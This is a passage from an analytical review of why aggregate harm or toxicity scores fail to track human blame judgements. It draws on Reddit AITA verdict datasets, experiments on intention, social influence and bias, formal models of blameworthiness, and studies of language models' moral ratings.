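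pᵢ ~ Dirichlet(α),  Yᵢ ~ Multinomial(pᵢ, Nᵢ)

The first part describes how the true proportions of verdicts vary from story to story, and Lourie and colleagues fit α to the whole collection. The second treats each verdict as a random draw from its story's true proportions. Together, they give a range of plausible proportions for each story, which is wide for a story with eight verdicts and narrow for one with eight hundred. The ceiling is the oracle's average score over those ranges.

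The ceiling on the test stories is a macro-F1 of 0.707. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the five verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Humans scored 0.490, and the language models that Lourie and colleagues trained scored well below that. A model that scored 0.65 would be close to the ceiling, although it would look mediocre against a perfect 1. The ceiling assumes that commenters judge independently. If they copy one another, the counts show more agreement than there is among readers' own opinions, and the ceiling is too high.

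The corpus also includes 10,000 pairs of short actions taken from the stories' titles, such as putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. Crowdworkers chose the less ethical action in each pair. On this task, the ceiling was 0.846 and human performance was 0.804. People agree more about actions alone than about whole stories with their excuses and complications, although choosing between two options is also easier than among five.

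The Moral Dilemma Dataset is newer and smaller. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) built it for *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* to compare the spread of human verdicts with that of language models' answers. They began with 22,451 posts from July to December 2024 and kept only the NTA and YTA verdicts. They report that these make up 98.6% of the total, but their separate figures of 63% and 27% add up to only 90%. For each dilemma they recorded the full split and a consensus score from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (unanimity). The two invented posts above would score 0.55 and 0.95.

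Language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text and might simply reproduce a memorised verdict. Russo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every post without AITA jargon, then asked it three times whether the new version seemed to come from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never attributed to AITA, which left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements.

This precaution is sensible, but it has drawbacks. The surviving posts are the ones least like AITA posts, so they may not be typical of the forum. The models were also given a retelling of the text that the human commenters judged. If a rewrite of Mara's story left out the forgotten phone, the human verdicts would still reflect an excuse missing from the models' version. Dropping ESH and NAH also removes the cases where readers blamed both parties or neither.

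In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) studied what moral problems people face in daily life and how others judge them, rather than trying to build a classifier of blame. Their collection is by far the largest of the three, with 369,161 posts and about 11 million comments from April 2018 to July 2021. Instead of labelling each post, they scored it by the percentage of verdicts against the narrator (YTA or ESH). They weighted each comment by its upvotes because most readers vote without commenting, but this made little difference, as the weighted and unweighted percentages correlated at 0.96.

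### What readers condemn

Yudkin and colleagues read several hundred posts and listed 29 types of dilemma. People labelled 5,090 posts by type, and a model trained on those labels sorted the rest. A post can belong to several types. To compare how harshly readers judged each type, the researchers used the 89% of posts in which the narrator had done the thing being judged. On average, 31% of the verdicts went against the narrator. The table gives some of the results.

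| What the narrator may have done | Verdicts against the narrator |
|---|---|
| Cheated in a cooperative or trusting situation | 45.3% |
| Been deliberately dishonest | 43.2% |
| Passed judgement on someone | 42.7% |
| Harmed or offended someone on purpose | 39.2% |
| Overreacted | 38.0% |
| Concealed information | 35.1% |
| Harmed or offended someone by accident | 34.7% |
| Had an inappropriate private feeling | 28.1% |
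| Failed to do what someone close expected | 23.6% |

Readers condemned cheating and lying more often than deliberate harm. Across the broader groups, dilemmas about honesty drew negative verdicts 35.7% of the time, and dilemmas about harm and offence 33.0%. That difference is statistically significant because there are hundreds of thousands of posts, but it is very small (0.07 standard deviations). The gap between cheating and deliberate harm is larger, at 0.15 standard deviations.

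Yudkin and colleagues warn that these figures do not hold severity constant. People bring uncertain cases to AITA, so the worst harms are probably missing. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a forum for non-violent conflicts, which would probably rule out Mara's deliberate slam. Much of the "harm" in the data consists of insults and tactless remarks. The results therefore don't establish that people think lying is worse than injury, but they do show that readers often blame narrators for conduct, such as cheating or being judgemental, that a score for physical or emotional injury might rate as mild.

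Intention seems to matter surprisingly little in AITA verdicts. Deliberate harm drew only 4.5 points more condemnation than accidental harm (0.12 standard deviations), whereas intent had an effect of 1.68 among Gaboriaud and colleagues' French students. The scales differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Vignettes state the agent's intention outright and keep everything else constant, whereas AITA posts differ in many other ways, and the narrator may have had a good reason for a deliberate insult or been careless in an accident. The forum's data are good evidence of which verdicts people give in ordinary conflicts, but they make it hard to isolate the effect of any one fact.

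Yudkin and colleagues tested whether the forum resembles life elsewhere by asking 510 people, chosen to match the US census, to describe an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong. A separate group judged these stories. Across the 29 types, the two sources correlated at 0.73 for how common each type was and 0.68 for how harshly people judged it. These correlations support the forum's record of broad patterns but provide little evidence about individual posts, because two groups can agree that cheating is worse than concealment and still disagree about whether a particular cheat had an excuse.

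The follow-up also asked a different question. The second group rated how far the writer was "in the wrong", whereas "asshole" is a judgement of character. The 0.68 suggests that the two questions usually produce similar rankings. But neither asks directly how much blame someone deserves, and in Cushman's experiments an outcome could affect judgements of blame much more than judgements of wrongness.

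### One side of the story

AITA readers hear from only one party to the conflict. Mara's brother can't question her account, and readers usually can't check that she looked at the door frame before she closed the door. They learn about foreknowledge, intention and control from the person with the most to gain from presenting them favourably. Readers can answer INFO when an account seems incomplete, but only 2.1% of the verdicts in a sample from Scruples were INFO.

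Wording may help the narrator too. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found narrators who wrote about themselves in the passive voice were more likely to be judged not at fault. "I was put in a difficult position" makes the narrator sound less responsible than "I started the argument". The correlation doesn't prove that the grammar changed anyone's mind, since people who really had less control may also use the passive more. A classifier could learn to associate the passive with innocence in either case.

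Most verdicts favour the narrator. NTA made up 65.32% of official verdicts in 2018 and 55.14% in 2019, according to Nguyen and colleagues. *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2025) found that readers blamed the narrator in only 22% of 33,421 posts whose narrators gave their age and gender. Some people probably post because they already believe they are right and want others to agree, and the forum's members complain about this. But we can't tell from these figures whether the narrators behaved well or just told their stories persuasively.

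The imbalance can make a poor classifier look good. Take 1,000 posts in which readers blamed 220 narrators and cleared 780. A program that ignores the text and always answers "not at fault" is 78% accurate. Another program that correctly identifies 110 of the blamed narrators but wrongly labels 90 of the others at fault is 80% accurate, only two points better than a program that never detects blame. Programs that ignore the text score poorly on macro-F1. In Scruples, a baseline that used only how common each verdict was scored 0.161. Accuracy figures from different years are also hard to compare, since the accuracy of a program that always answers NTA would have fallen by about ten points between 2018 and 2019.

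### How other readers' opinions affect a verdict

*Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) points out that Reddit votes are open to path dependency, meaning that early votes can influence later ones. This is a serious weakness when a single comment decides the verdict. A few early votes could help a witty accusation reach the top, making the official verdict that Mara is at fault even if most commenters would have cleared her.

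Goglia and colleagues looked for such influence when the official verdict appears, at the eighteenth hour. In 4,695 threads with about 4 million comments, they found that later commenters did not converge on the verdict. Disagreement within threads stayed roughly level after it appeared. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they calculated disagreement at each point from all the comments posted until then, and a few late comments can hardly change the result in a long thread.

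In their other, more informative comparison, Goglia and colleagues took the last 50 comments before the official verdict appeared and the first 50 afterwards in each of 800 threads. The mix of codes changed clearly, while two earlier batches of 50 barely differed from each other. People also gave fewer verdicts once the official one appeared. They interpret the overall pattern as resistance to the majority. But only 1% of users came back with a new verdict, so the later comments came almost entirely from different people. Readers who agree with a verdict may see no need to repeat it.

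An experiment can separate these possibilities better, because the same person judges before and after learning what others think. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,159 adults online and gave each two dilemmas from a pool of 135 AITA posts. Participants decided whether the narrator was at fault and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. They then saw information about AITA users' verdicts, without arguments, and answered again.

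Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group learned how many AITA users agreed and disagreed with them, which Chen and colleagues call controversy. Another learned what share of the commenters on each side sounded certain, as classified by a language model. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither and chose a topic for the dilemma instead. Chen and colleagues counted a judgement as weakened if the person switched sides or became less confident, and as strengthened if they kept their verdict and became more confident.

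| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Controversy | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The second column covers only people whose confidence could still rise, so the two columns have different bases. Just seeing the split tripled the rate of weakening. Most people still held firm, and many of those who had not been fully confident became more confident.

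Judgements weakened more often when participants were outnumbered or the other side sounded more certain. Among those who saw only the split, 27.3% of judgements weakened when the participant was in the minority and 7.9% when in the majority. Among those who saw only how certain each side sounded, 18.5% weakened when the other side sounded more certain and 5.3% when their own side sounded at least as certain.

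When people saw both kinds of information, certainty made a clear difference to people in the majority. Their judgements weakened in 4.0% of cases if their own side was at least as certain as the other, and in 11.7% if it was less certain. For people in the minority the figures were 18.1% and 20.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that confident allies may help a minority resist pressure. Their regression, which pools everyone who saw both, gives this some support, but the direct comparison within the minority does not.

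The random assignment makes it very likely that the displays caused the overall changes. The comparisons between majority and minority are less secure, because participants chose their own first verdicts, and people who choose an unpopular verdict may differ in other ways. The researchers also favoured divisive posts, and in 105 of the 135 the smaller side had at least 30% of the verdicts. They measured only immediate reactions to a tidy summary, in a largely English-speaking sample. They could not tell whether the revised judgements were better. They also found no consistent link between a dilemma's seriousness and how often judgements of it weakened.

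The experiment is compatible with the Reddit data. In many of the weakened judgements, participants lost confidence but kept their verdict, and a Reddit reader who becomes less sure may decide not to comment. That would fit the fall in verdicts after the official one appears, although neither study tested this explanation. The experiment does undermine the assumption that AITA verdicts are independent opinions. Chen and colleagues measured how certain each side was by counting comments instead of votes, partly because vote totals tend to lean heavily towards the majority or official verdict. Comments are a better choice, but commenters can also read one another's comments.

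### Who the judges are

Reddit's users are young, with 44% aged 18 to 29 according to a figure cited by Yudkin and colleagues. AITA voters are anonymous, so nobody knows whose opinions decide the official verdicts. Commenters are easier to study, because some have given their age and gender in their own posts. In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) identified 105,376 such users. About 69% were women, and the median birth year was 1998. People who disclose these details may not be typical, though they were only slightly more active than other users.

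Hou and colleagues then analysed 126,716 comments in which they knew the age and gender of both the commenter and the narrator. Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a narrator of their own gender, after adjusting for topic and for differences between individual posts and commenters. The preference was 5.43 points when the narrator and the other party were of different genders and disappeared when they were of the same gender, which suggests that commenters were taking sides. Commenters also favoured narrators closer to their own age, by about one point for each step closer (for example, when a 20-year-old judged another 20-year-old rather than a 30-year-old). This effect was strongest among the youngest commenters.

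Betti and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In their raw data, the odds of a verdict against the narrator were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. They suspected that men and women were posting about different things, so they paired posts by men with similar posts by women of about the same age. In 699 such pairs, readers blamed the man 6 percentage points more often. Raters read 100 of the pairs and judged only 63% to be about similar situations. The gap was 3 points and not statistically significant in the similar pairs, but 30 points in the rest. By topic, a clear bias against men remained only in stories about friendship and relationships.

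The matching is strong evidence that most of the raw gap comes from what people post, but it does not justify the paper's title. The 95% interval for the truly similar pairs runs from 10 points in men's favour to 16 points against them, so there could still be a bias large enough to matter to any narrator.

The two findings can also both be true, because they concern different questions. Betti and colleagues tested whether the community as a whole treats men more harshly, and Hou and colleagues tested whether individuals favour their own gender. If half the judges were men and half were women, equal favouritism on each side would cancel out. But women wrote about 81% of the comments that Hou and colleagues analysed. If every commenter favoured their own gender by the average of 3.18 points, female narrators would benefit in 81% of the comments they received and male narrators in 19%, which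 would leave women about 2 points ahead. An advantage that small would not show up in Betti and colleagues' matched pairs. It would hardly ever change the label of a post that readers split 95 to 5, but it could easily decide one that they split 51 to 49.

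## Why can an aggregate harm score fail to follow blame?

Even if a developer solved the problems with AITA's verdicts and had a trustworthy blame judgement for every story, an aggregate harm score could still fail to predict those judgements. It could fail in four ways, each of which needs a different fix. The score may leave out facts that blame depends on. It may include them but combine them by the wrong rule. It may add up all the harm in a story without regard to who did it. Or it may change with the wording of an account, although the judgement is about the conduct.

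### When the score lacks the facts

The four cases below are invented, with harm and blame both on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Invented case | Harm | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| A man shoves someone on purpose and injures him | 6 | 9 |
| A man bumps into someone by accident and causes the same injury | 6 | 2 |
| A man tries to shove someone and misses | 0 | 8 |
| A man reads his sister's diary and she never finds out | 0 | 6 |

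Any program that predicts the blame column from the harm column alone must make the same prediction for both cases with a harm score of 6. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their blame scores, 5.5. For the two cases with a harm score of 0, it is 7. The best possible predictions of blame from harm are therefore higher for the men who injured nobody than for the men who injured someone.

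To see how little the harm column can explain, let S be the score, B the blame judgement and f any rule that turns scores into predictions. Write E[B | S] for the average blame among cases with the same score, and Var(B | S) for the variance of blame among them. The average squared error of the predictions has two parts:

E[(B − f(S))²] = E[Var(B | S)] + E[(E[B | S] − f(S))²]

A good rule can reduce the second part to zero by predicting the average blame at each score. No rule can reduce the first part, because it comes from cases that have the same score and different blame. The total variance of blame also has two parts, Var(B) = Var(E[B | S]) + E[Var(B | S)]. The share of it that any rule can explain is therefore at most

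Var(E[B | S]) / Var(B)

In the example, blame averages 6.25. The squared distances from that average add up to 28.75 for the four blame ratings and 2.25 for the four best predictions (5.5, 5.5, 7 and 7). The limit is therefore 2.25/28.75, or about 8%. This limit is the same for a straight line and a large neural network, and more training data cannot raise it.

If the program used only whether each act was deliberate, the limit would be 84%, and adding the harm would raise it to 93%. The remaining 7% is the difference in blame between the failed shove and the diary, which are both deliberate and harmless.

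How well a harm score can track blame also depends on the mix of cases. If a collection contained only injuries from deliberate shoves and uneventful encounters, harm would predict blame perfectly, because there would be no accidents or failed attempts. A harm score could do very well on that collection but badly on a forum where people mostly write about accidents.

*When empathy leads to aggression* reports a reversal among real participants much like the invented one. On average, they supported a punishment of 54.53 for someone who deliberately hurt a person, 37.06 for someone who deliberately directed aggression at an object, and 21.38 for someone who hurt a person by accident. The match isn't exact, since damage to an object is still harm and the participants rated punishment, not blame. But most people would presumably consider an injured person the worse outcome, and a severity score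 that agreed with them would rank the accident above the aggression toward an object, reversing the order of the punishment ratings.

Severity does carry some information about blame. Li and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that observers generally judge more harshly as the victim's suffering increases. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* reports a smaller effect for severity than for intention or for whether harm occurred. Before receiving any electrical stimulation to the head, participants gave the agent in each story between 0 and 6 punishment tokens. Agents who meant harm got 3.68 on average, and those who didn't got 0.97. Partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after removing the effects of the others, was 0.833 for intention, 0.765 for whether a harmful outcome occurred and 0.449 for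 how severe the harm was.

### When the score combines the facts by the wrong rule

A developer could respond by adding an intention rating to the composite. This supplies the missing fact, but a weighted sum may still use it wrongly. Suppose that blame equals the harm if the agent intended it and zero if the agent has a complete excuse. With invented harms of 2 and 8, the correct values and the best that a weighted sum can do are as follows:

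| | Correct blame | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, complete excuse | 0 | −1.5 |
| Severe harm, complete excuse | 0 | 1.5 |
| Minor harm, intended | 2 | 3.5 |
| Severe harm, intended | 8 | 6.5 |

In a weighted sum, going from minor to severe harm always adds the same amount, whatever the agent's state of mind. The correct increase is 0 for the excused agent and 6 for the other, but the sum adds their average, 3, in both cases. It therefore assigns more blame to a fully excused person as the injury gets worse. The sum still explains 79% of the variation in blame, so a developer who looked only at that figure might accept the score.

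Giving excuses a negative weight doesn't help, because a deduction large enough to cancel the blame for a death would take the blame for a bruise far below zero. Taking the maximum of several harm categories doesn't help either, because an excuse leaves the highest harm rating unchanged. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa recommend checking the weights of their medical harm score with a Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. That might well improve a summary of medical harm, but a weighted sum can't reproduce a product, whatever weights the experts choose.

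The best evidence on whether people multiply concerns punishment. Ginther, Bonnie and colleagues (2016), in *Parsing the Behavioral and Brain Mechanisms of Third-Party Punishment*, had 23 people lie in a brain scanner and read 64 short stories about a man called John. John's state of mind was blameless, negligent, reckless or purposeful, and the harm ranged from almost nothing to death. Each state of mind appeared equally often with each level of harm. Participants then chose a punishment on a scale where 3 meant a day in jail and 6 meant a year.

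The two facts together raised punishment by more than the sum of their separate effects, and participants gave this joint effect more weight than either fact alone. The result is stronger than it looks because moving from 3 to 6 on the scale multiplies the jail term by 365, so even adding the effects on the scale would multiply the time served. Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in 2014: according to their abstract on QxMD, a medical paper index, unintended harms may go unpunished "regardless of their magnitude".

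In blame ratings, by contrast, intention does not seem to multiply harm. Among Gaboriaud and colleagues' students, who rated both blame and wrongness, a harmful outcome added 0.85 points when the act was unintentional and 0.71 when it was intentional. Multiplication would have made the second figure much larger. Cushman also found that state of mind and outcome affected blame almost independently. Even for punishment, the evidence is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Gaboriaud's group, *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments*, intent mattered more when the agent had caused the harm, but no more when the outcome was harmful than when it was neutral.

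The kind of accident may explain part of the disagreement. Some of Ginther and colleagues' stories made John plainly blameless. But an unintentional act may still be careless, and people can reasonably blame carelessness more when it does damage. For ordinary blame ratings, then, leaving intention out of a score probably causes far more error than including it by the wrong rule. The rule matters most for punishment and for cases where the person is fully excused.

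### A formal definition of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a formula in which an excuse can cancel nearly all of the blame. It gives the degree to which a person who did action *a* is blameworthy for a bad outcome φ. They compare *a* with each other action *a′* that the person could have taken:

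δ = max(0, Pr(φ if *a*) − Pr(φ if *a′*))

This is how much more likely the outcome was under *a* than under *a′*. They then reduce δ if the alternative would have cost the person more. The cost c of an action can include effort, danger and distress, and N is a number greater than any of the costs:

degree relative to *a′* = δ × [N − max(0, c(*a′*) − c(*a*))] / N

The person's degree of blameworthiness for φ is the highest value across all the alternatives. The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse.

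In one of their cases, a doctor is too lazy to read the literature about a medication. The literature warns of dire side effects for patients with a certain heart condition, and a patient with that condition takes the medication and dies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a patient has a 30% chance of dying on this medication and a 2% chance on a safer one, so δ is 0.28. If reading the warning costs the doctor 1 unit and N is 20, the doctor's degree of blameworthiness is 0.28 × 19/20, or about 0.27. If the doctor could have obtained the safer medication only by driving through a war zone, at a cost of 18, the degree falls to 0.28 × 2/20, or about 0.03, although the risk to the patient is the same.

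The result depends heavily on which probabilities go into the formula. The doctor honestly believed that the medication was harmless. On that belief, both drugs carry the same risk, so δ is zero and the doctor is blameless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject this answer and use the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading the literature. They treat a driver who feels perfectly safe after several beers the same way. This is sensible, but someone must decide what the agent ought to have known before the calculation can begin, and that is the main disagreement in many disputes about negligence.

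The formula doesn't include how severe the outcome is or whether it happened. It uses the probabilities from before the act, so the doctor's degree of blame is the same even if the patient survives. Raising the risk of a headache from 2% to 30% would also give the same result as raising the risk of death by the same amount. Judging how much someone is to blame overall would require both the agency that this definition measures and the severity that a harm score measures.

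Intention is defined separately from blameworthiness. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. Louis plants a bomb under a lunch table to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance and is having lunch with Sibella. If the bomb is equally likely to kill each of them, Louis is equally blameworthy for both deaths, but he intended only Rufus's, because he would have planted the bomb even if it couldn't hurt Sibella.

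We can't simply add degrees of blameworthiness across people either. If every fisherman in a large fleet overfishes, the stock collapses. If each fisherman rightly expected the others to overfish whatever he did, his own restraint would hardly have changed the risk, so his degree of blameworthiness is close to 0. But if we treat the fleet as a single agent that could have limited its catch, its degree is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide that blame among the fishermen.

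### When the roles change places

Suppose Mara slams the door on purpose and each sibling posts about it on AITA. Mara writes that she broke her brother's fingers, and he writes that his sister broke his. Both posts describe the same two broken fingers, so the total harm is the same, but readers should answer YTA to Mara and NTA to her brother.

Suppose the narrator does harm h₁ to the other party, who does harm h₂ to the narrator. If they swap roles, the total, h₁ + h₂, stays the same, but the verdict depends on something more like h₁ − h₂, which changes sign. If a collection contained both parties' versions of every conflict, each total would appear equally often with the narrator at fault and with the other party at fault, so the total would explain none of the variation in verdicts.

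Real collections are less balanced, so the total might look useful in them. If most people who post about serious injuries are the ones who suffered them, high totals will tend to occur with NTA verdicts. But a program that relied on this pattern would clear Mara too. Two separate scores, one for each direction, would fix this problem but still wouldn't distinguish Mara's deliberate slam from her accident.

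*The blame game* (2023), a study of how AITA users assign blame, also mentions earlier research in which victims could escape blame. If victims can escape blame, being harmed affects how readers judge a person's own conduct, and subtracting one harm from the other won't fully capture the effect of a change of roles.

People may blame several parties for the same event, and for different reasons. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked 1,153 people in three studies about harmful decisions made by AI systems. Blame of the developers depended largely on how fair the decision seemed, while blame of the users depended more on how harmful it seemed. Neither made much difference to blame of the system, which depended on whether participants thought machines could suitably be blamed. A harm score for the decision gives one number for all three parties, and that number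 would be most closely related to blame of the users.

### When the score measures the words

In the shove example, cases with the same score differed in blame. A toxicity score can also fail by giving the same conduct different scores, since a polite account of the door accident would probably score lower than the brother's obscene one.

*Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (2024) uses Perspective's severe toxicity score. This is a reasonable choice for studying online discussions, where writing a hateful comment is itself the conduct in question. Using the score is a mistake when the text reports some other conduct. For example, a moderation tool may flag a post in which a victim describes racist abuse.

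The same study warns that Perspective's developers update the model regularly, so a text's score changes over time. The study's Reddit scores date from August 2023 to February 2024, and its Wikipedia scores from before 2018. An old comment's score may therefore change only because the software was updated, which doesn't make the comment's author any more or less culpable.

### What one number merges

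Even a score that avoided the confusion about wording and roles could still combine considerations that people weigh separately. At least eight can end up in the same number: severity, norm violation, rights, fairness, honesty, role duties, character and offensiveness.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suggest how many considerations an aggregate score has to merge. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had written between 10 and 30 criteria each for a good moral analysis. They had 11 language models write criteria for the same dilemmas and, in 100 of them, counted the criteria that appeared on only one side. Consequences, harm or benefit were the subject of 917 of the 2,542 criteria that only the philosophers listed and 878 of the 5,748 that only the models listed, so most of the criteria counted on each side were about something else. These counts exclude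 criteria that both sides listed, so they don't measure how much of a complete analysis concerns harm.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Follow the Norm* that severity and norm violation can vary independently. Revealing a friend's secret out of honesty may cause harm, and reporting fraud may do good even though it breaks the norm of loyalty. The researchers use this distinction to frame their experiments on language models, and don't test whether it holds in human judgement. *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* offers more direct evidence. People who were told to share a victim's pain in that study punished accidental harm more but didn't rate it as more wrong.

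The undetected diary reader harms nobody in any obvious way, but he violates his sister's right to privacy. There is less experimental evidence here for rights than for the other considerations, and the case for treating them separately rests mainly on an argument about abortion. *Morals and harm* (2016), a reader's letter in The Psychologist, argues that people on both sides of the abortion debate disagree about matters of principle, such as a woman's rights, which can't be reduced to whether anyone is harmed.

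Fairness has better support. In Lima and colleagues' first study, people blamed developers and users more when an AI system's explanation showed that it had based its decision on something like race or gender. But fairness, too, can mean different things. Splitting a bonus equally and splitting it in proportion to work can both count as fair, and who has a complaint depends on which standard is used.

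Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use that example in a broader argument about how researchers test the moral reasoning of language models. They distinguish values, which are what someone cares about, from norms, which determine what follows in a particular case. A utilitarian and a Kantian may care equally about harm. The utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, while the Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total, so the two can reach opposite verdicts on the same act. A measure of how strongly someone responds to harm therefore can't predict their verdict.

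Kierans and colleagues formally distinguish testing a model's grasp of values from testing its grasp of norms. A test of values checks whether the model predicts how a population's judgements on a question would be distributed. A test of norms checks whether it can derive a judgement from a theory's principles and the relevant facts of the case. A model could pass either test and fail the other. They call it a problem of construct validity when a benchmark measures values but its makers report competence with norms, because the benchmark doesn't measure what its makers say it does. Using a harm score to measure blame is the same kind of mistake.

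In the data described in earlier sections, blame varied with honesty and role duties as well as harm. AITA readers condemned cheating and lying more often than deliberate harm, and people higher in a hierarchy receive more blame for the same bad result. A score for the result alone would miss both patterns.

Character affects judgements too. Participants in *When empathy leads to aggression* rated the perpetrator's meanness at 42.25 when the target was an object and 26.43 when a person came to harm by accident. These ratings of the perpetrator closely followed the punishment ratings. Offensiveness, finally, concerns how people express themselves. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* notes that different definitions of toxic speech cover obscene language, personal attacks, extremism, violence and harassment. A swearword and a campaign of harassment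 can both raise the same score, though the harassment is far more blameworthy.

Some language models also combine separate judgements without being told to. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Human ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated across the 68 sentences, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was much higher for several openly available models. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, rated the grammar of two correct sentences on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to the sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to the one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

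The closed commercial models kept grammar separate from morality, but some of their ratings of monetary value correlated with morality. Cho and colleagues put an irrelevant object, such as a watch, into the background of each action and asked the models how valuable it was. GPT-5.4 nano's answers correlated at 0.61 with the logarithm of the real price and at 0.46 with people's moral judgements of the action. For Qwen 2.5 7B the figures were 0.30 and 0.73, so its ratings followed the morality of the action more closely than the object's price.

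The effect ran almost entirely in one direction. Grammar and price had little effect on the models' moral ratings, which had correlations of at least 0.91 with human ones. Cho and colleagues also reversed the pattern of internal activity in Qwen that corresponds to moral value. This raised the correlation between Qwen's ratings of economic value and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, which is good evidence that moral information had been interfering with those ratings.

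This could be a problem for composite harm scores, because a component that looks purely factual, such as the cost of the damage, may already reflect some disapproval of the person who caused it. Cho and colleagues didn't test ratings of severity or blame, so the problem is plausible but not established. Their results give no reason to distrust the models' moral ratings themselves.

### If people see every wrong as a harm

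Supporters of dyadic morality would reject the zeros in the invented example. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) argue that people perceive harm in everything they condemn, and that the more harmful an act seems, the more immoral it seems. Their paper opens with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers immediately think the man did something immoral, although "gish" isn't a word.

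The theory can also account for supposedly harmless wrongs, such as eating one's dead dog. Schein and Gray object that the researchers decided these acts were harmless, and that participants see substantial harm in them when asked. By the same reasoning, people may think that a diary reader harms his sister even if she never finds out, and that a failed shove is harmful because it was dangerous. A score of perceived harm might then follow blame quite well. If raters gave the four invented cases 9, 2, 7 and 5 for perceived harm, in the order of the table, a straight line fitted to those ratings would explain 97% of the variation in blame.

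But the deliberate shove and the accidental bump caused the same injury. Raters could give them 9 and 2 only if they knew which was deliberate and took it into account. Schein and Gray build this into their definition of harm, which requires an intentional agent as well as a victim. Dyadic theorists writing in The Psychologist also accept that many harmful events, such as car accidents, aren't immoral. Their theory therefore supports a score that already includes the agent's intention, but not a score for injuries, wording or the likely effects of a chatbot's answer. The variance limit also applies to perceived harm, and it is higher only because the rating includes the information about intention that the original score lacked.

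A rating like this may also be partly a judgement of blame. Schein and Gray hold that judgements of harm and immorality influence each other, so people who think an act immoral come to see more harm in it. When a rating already includes a moral judgement, it can be strongly related to punishment. In *Why we don't always punish*, participants' punishments and awards of compensation rose very steeply with their own ratings of how morally severe each crime was (d = 3.47). Such ratings may be useful for prediction, but they are much less useful to an employer who needs to explain why one nurse deserves more blame than another, because they don't show whether the difference came from the injury, the intention or the rater's dislike of the nurse.

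Immorality also differs from blame. A rating of perceived harm would follow blame in the case of four-year-old Mara only if it reflected her age as well as her intention. In *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, Pizarro and Tannenbaum replied that an earlier version of the theory might be too simple to explain several findings about moral judgement. Schein and Gray acknowledge that the earlier version's claims "outpaced the evidence", but believe that newer studies have narrowed the gap.

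### Where a harm score is the right tool

A score that ignores fault is the right kind for decisions such as triage. A nurse deciding whether Mara's brother or another patient should see a doctor first needs to know how badly each is hurt. Whether Mara slammed the door on purpose makes no difference to that decision.

Content moderation often begins with a similar decision. *Technological Solutions to Online Toxicity* describes systems that flag potentially harmful content. On some platforms, human moderators then review that content and make the final decision. A score can put a credible threat ahead of a mild insult in the moderators' queue. Whether to ban the author is a separate decision, for which the moderators may need to read the whole conversation.

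A chatbot developer deciding which requests the system should refuse can also use a harm score. The same question about poisons might come from a novelist or a murderer, and the developer usually can't tell which, so the decision has to depend largely on what the answer could be used for. *PluriHarms* (2026) measures how harmful people think such requests are, using prompts generated at graded levels of harm. The average human rating rose steadily with the level, but people disagreed more about prompts at the intermediate and high levels, so it would help a developer to keep the spread of the ratings as well as the average.

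Researchers can also use severity to study blame if they measure it separately. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the severity of each of their 135 AITA dilemmas from 1 to 7, and averaged three independent ratings. The model saw only the post, so Reddit's verdicts and the participants' answers could not influence its ratings. An earlier version of the scheme also rated, among other things, how reversible the consequences were and how unevenly they fell on the people involved, but the researchers dropped these ratings largely because they rose and fell with severity. All of these ratings describe the outcome, and combining them loses little information. If the researchers had combined severity with the narrator's intentions, they could not have tested whether severity made a difference by itself.

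## How well do word features and trained classifiers predict verdicts?

A score that leaves out intention, duty and excuses should predict AITA verdicts poorly. No one appears to have tested this directly by running a toxicity or harm score over several thousand posts and publishing a comparison with readers' verdicts. Researchers have tried to predict verdicts from grammar and vocabulary, and have trained neural networks on the verdicts themselves, but this work is only indirect evidence of how well Perspective or a harm judge would predict them.

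The missing test would not be hard to set up. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) ran comments through Perspective and the moderation services of Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI, keeping the highest value each service returned. It also had four large language models rate the same comments from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism (prejudice against disabled people), then collected 2,600 human ratings of both qualities for comparison. A researcher could adapt this design by replacing the human ratings with the share of readers who blamed each narrator.

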